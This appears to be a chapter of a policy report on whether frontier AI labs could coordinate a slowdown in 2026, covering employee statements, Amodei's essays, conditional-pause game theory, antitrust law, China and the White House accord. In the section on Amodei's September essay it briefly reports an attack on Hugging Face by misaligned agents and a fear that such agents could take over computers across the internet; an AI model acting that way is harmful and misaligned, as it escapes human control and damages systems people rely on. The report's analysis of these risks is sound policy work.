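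## Whether labs can slow down together

If every lab pauses for the same six months, none loses its lead. During 2026, leaders and employees of most of the big American labs said they wanted the option of slowing down together. By the start of December, these labs had accepted more outside scrutiny but had not agreed to any limit on the pace of development.

### What the labs and their employees asked for

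On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It began with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later reached 1,386. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Altman did not sign, though he said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

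The signatories of the statement wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Some news reports described this as a request to slow down the release of new models, but the signatories didn't go that far. Someone could support developing the tools while hoping nobody would ever use them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a subtler reason for signing, which was to create common knowledge that labs may need to coordinate. That could weaken the self-fulfilling expectation of a race.

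In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers could learn a lot from the models of 2026, and he believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over computers across the whole internet.

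His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuous access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others. For the third step, the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked four possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Governments might next agree to test models before release, then to limit how fast AI improves itself, and finally to restrict the overall rate of development.

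According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the heads of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But they did not all endorse the same thing. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators and said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". His company, OpenAI, had called for mandatory national safety rules a few days earlier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and connected it to his company's proposal for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

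Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not stop AI from speeding up its own development inside the labs. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models.

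### A promise that depends on everyone else

Campaigners had been asking for something more definite since the start of the year. In February, according to the campaign group PauseAI (2026), more than 300 people marched past AI companies' London offices to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause. Another group, StopTheRace.AI, has organised protests at the labs' San Francisco offices. It wants the head of every major lab to promise to pause frontier development if every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same", as the writer Robin Sloan, who joined one of its marches, put it.

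According to the group's account in SFist (2026), Hassabis had already said at Davos in January that he would be open to a conditional pause, and Amodei had said he would "figure something out" if the two of them were the only ones in the race. Michael Trazzi, who helps organise the protests, objects that chief executives who say what they expect to do have not committed to doing it.

Grace's simplest game shows why a conditional promise is easier to make than a decision to stop alone. Both players score 0 if they hold back and −1 if they both build. Suppose each player can make a binding promise to hold back if the other promises the same. Each scores 0 if both promise, but if either refuses, both build and score −1. Promising therefore never does worse than refusing, and it does better if the other player also promises.

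This depends on nobody being able to cheat. A player who secretly builds while the other holds back still gains 9. If inspectors catch the cheating early and both players return to building, the cheater loses 1. With these numbers, a player gains on average by cheating unless inspectors catch it more than 90% of the time. An additional penalty of 20 for being caught lowers that threshold to 30%.

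The players' beliefs about the danger also affect how much inspection they need. At the 50% risk of disaster that Grace considers, a player has nothing to gain from cheating on a rival that holds back. A lab convinced of the danger mostly needs reassurance that others will stop. If a lab considers the danger small, inspectors and penalties are needed to keep it from cheating and to let its rivals trust it.

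Labs also have to decide what starts the pause. If each lab promises to stop once all the others have stopped, none of them has to go first. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions has the same problem. The labs could instead agree to stop together, say thirty days after the last lab signs. They would also need to define what counts as a pause, such as whether it covers experiments on existing models, and decide who judges whether a rival's promise is credible and when the pause ends.

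*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a similar pledge for employees, which includes some of these terms. Each signer would stop work on advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier lab signed. The proposal leaves both numbers open and suggests first asking employees which version, if any, they would sign. Astral Codex Ten reports that MIRI is using the same kind of conditional pledge for a march on Washington, which it will hold if 100,000 people sign up.

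Requiring every lab to join a pause protects each one from being the only lab to stop, but it also gives each one a veto. If eight labs each have an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all eight agree only 43% of the time. If seven are enough, the chance rises to 81%, but a lab that refuses can carry on while the others wait. Requiring fewer than all the labs is therefore safe only if those left out are too far behind to catch up during the pause, or if governments can restrain them, for example by limiting their supply of chips.

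No major lab appears to have made the promise. The version in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* explicitly includes Chinese companies, so an American chief executive who made it would give up nothing if they refused. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. The first reason doesn't apply to a pause that includes those states. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause that covered everyone, or whether the other two reasons would be enough for him to oppose it.

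### Antitrust law

American law may prevent labs from promising one another to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and an agreement to delay better products resembles an agreement to limit output. Concern for safety is not a reliable defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work. Even a public offer to stop if rivals stop could attract antitrust scrutiny, because it invites competitors to agree.

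The labs can avoid much of this problem by asking governments to make the rules. Competitors are generally free to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did something close to this. If Congress then limited the pace of AI development, each lab would be following a law rather than an agreement with its rivals. A lab can also delay its own model or let in outside evaluators without consulting its rivals. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to improve safety.

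A direct agreement between labs would be the quickest way to slow down together. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he wants the government to grant the labs a waiver. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful labs in one country would then set the limits for everyone. Officials could partly answer him by restricting the waiver to safety standards and the timing of large training runs, publishing the terms and attending the meetings, but companies left out of the talks would still have no vote.

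### The argument that China would not stop

The American government objects mainly that China won't slow down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. Trump dismissed Amodei's concerns and said that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*.

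This is a good argument against a long American pause that China ignores. It is much weaker against a short delay, or against a conditional promise that would lapse if Chinese labs refused to join. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or about a ninth of a twelve-month lead. But the extra year or two Amodei hopes for would use up the whole lead. He would try to gain that time by keeping controls on chip exports and limiting China's remote access to data centres. If those measures failed, his plan would need China's cooperation.

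He expects a speed limit to be easier to negotiate than a pause, because going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison helps explain why rivals might both want a limit, but inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell how a lab uses a model on its own computers. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers the necessary cooperation between countries "highly unrealistic" at present.

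The administration has also shown that it can delay American labs. Fortune (2026) reports that earlier in 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because of officials' concerns. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* adds that both companies complied voluntarily until the government reversed its orders. These interventions were short and affected releases, not training, but officials didn't need a new law or treaty, and they didn't wait for China to do the same.

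### Whether the labs want protection from competitors

Many people suspect that leading labs support regulation because it would protect them from competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself, particularly when the company proposing the rules was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that if only rich companies can afford to follow the rules, the leading labs would be able to write them and keep others out. He also points out that Amodei never explains who would supervise the regulators.

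Some evidence suggests the fear is sincere. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Altman postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing because of safety concerns. Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this a "very substantial" delay in such a close race.

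A company's willingness to bear costs is only moderate evidence of its motives, because caution can also be profitable. One analyst told TheWrap that investors were being asked to pay for Anthropic's credibility on safety, which an essay like Amodei's reinforces. When Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, its shares rose by about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Coxon's resignation is harder to explain as marketing, but it is evidence of what some employees believe, not of which laws their companies will support.

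The labs' lobbying is a better guide to that. New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

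People can also judge a rule by whom it would hold back, whatever the motives behind it. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would delay the leading lab most, since a lab that was catching up would not have to wait. Licences, audits and resident evaluators are more likely to protect incumbents, because large companies can afford them more easily.

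### What Amodei's speed limit would do

Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five elements. Labs would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would check the models. Labs would have to accept embedded evaluators. Regulators could block a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no figures for the thresholds.

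The remaining element is a speed limit. After training a much more capable model, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version.

To see when the wait would matter, suppose a lab needs 180 days to develop its next model using its old one, and that a newly trained model would speed up this research. The lab works at its old speed during the wait and at the higher speed afterward. The table gives the number of days until the next model is ready, ignoring other limits such as computing power.

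| How much the new model speeds up research | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 150 | 152 | 160 | 165 |
| 2 times | 90 | 97 | 120 | 135 |
| 10 times | 18 | 31 | 72 | 99 |

If AI contributes little to research, the rule barely slows progress. If AI makes research ten times faster, a 90-day wait makes the next model take more than five times as long, but 99 days is still much less than 180. This supports the objection from Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's rules. The speed limit would stop a lab from producing new generations within weeks, but it would not hold progress to its present rate.

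Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project criticise the plan to approve models case by case. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so companies could continue as before with a "stamp of approval". A fixed wait avoids this problem because a regulator can enforce it without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

### How employees, donors and the public contributed

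Employees have probably had more influence on the labs than protesters have. They wrote and signed the July statement, and Coxon's warning came days before the September agreement. Amodei also describes quieter pressure from recruits. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. However, thezvi worries that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they fit in.

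After the September agreement, some employees began organising to hold their chief executives to it. Pamela Mishkin set up the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff to connect people across companies, and Cassie Pritchard is trying to form a labour union focused on safety. Such groups could make a conditional promise more credible, because a lab would struggle to break it secretly if hundreds of staff were watching.

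Donors mostly contributed indirectly. Amodei named METR, which depends on donations, as an example of the embedded evaluators he wanted.

Public concern has given politicians a reason to act, but there is not yet agreement on what they should do. The November exit poll showed widespread worry about AI, but people who are worried do not necessarily support a pause. About half of the protesters at StopTheRace.AI's events come from the AI safety community, and most of the rest are opponents of data centres, who may want different laws.

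### What had changed by December 2026

On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: technical controls on their models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator to test whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to receive the results. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common testing method and names no government auditor. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards, so they will largely write their own.

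Embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic. Hosting them is the commitment most likely to help with a future pause, because they could tell other labs whether a rival had really stopped. But thezvi reports that the labs have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution had warned that the companies would keep control of such checks until they settled and published the terms.

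The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it and hoped for further cooperation. A hotline could reduce the danger of an accident and give officials some practice talking about AI, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

Congress has several proposals to consider. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Amodei's five elements are still an outline rather than a bill. The table lists separately what people have said, what they have promised, and what has changed.

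| Effort | What people said | What they committed to | Known effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | The world may need a way to slow AI | Nothing | None |
| Amodei's September essay and the replies | Four labs' leaders favoured a slower pace | Anthropic and OpenAI promised access for evaluators | None directly |
| Conditional pause campaign | Two chief executives sounded open to it | Nothing | None |
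| White House Accord | Companies should control and test their models | Voluntary controls, audits and board oversight | None |
| US–China talks | Both governments should cooperate | A hotline for incidents | None |
| Amodei's November essay | Congress should limit the speed of self-improvement | Nothing permanent | At least six weeks' delay to one model and a 14-day wait |

In the table, the only known effects on pace come from Anthropic alone. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise. If a rival kept to METR's latest trend, its models' time horizon would grow by about 30% in six weeks.

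Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases suggest that the September agreement had not led Google to hold back its products as Anthropic did. They don't prove that Google ignored Hassabis's endorsement, because it may have trained those models earlier or slowed other work.

Even if every lab had matched Anthropic's six-week delay, the benefit would have been modest. In the earlier illustration of how much work it takes to make AI safe, a year's delay on a short timeline raised the chance of success by about six percentage points. At that rate, six weeks would raise it by less than one.

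METR's November chart shows no slowdown across the industry, but the September agreement has hardly had time to affect it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models on the chart, nine days before Amodei published his first essay, and Anthropic will not begin pretraining its delayed model until January at the earliest.
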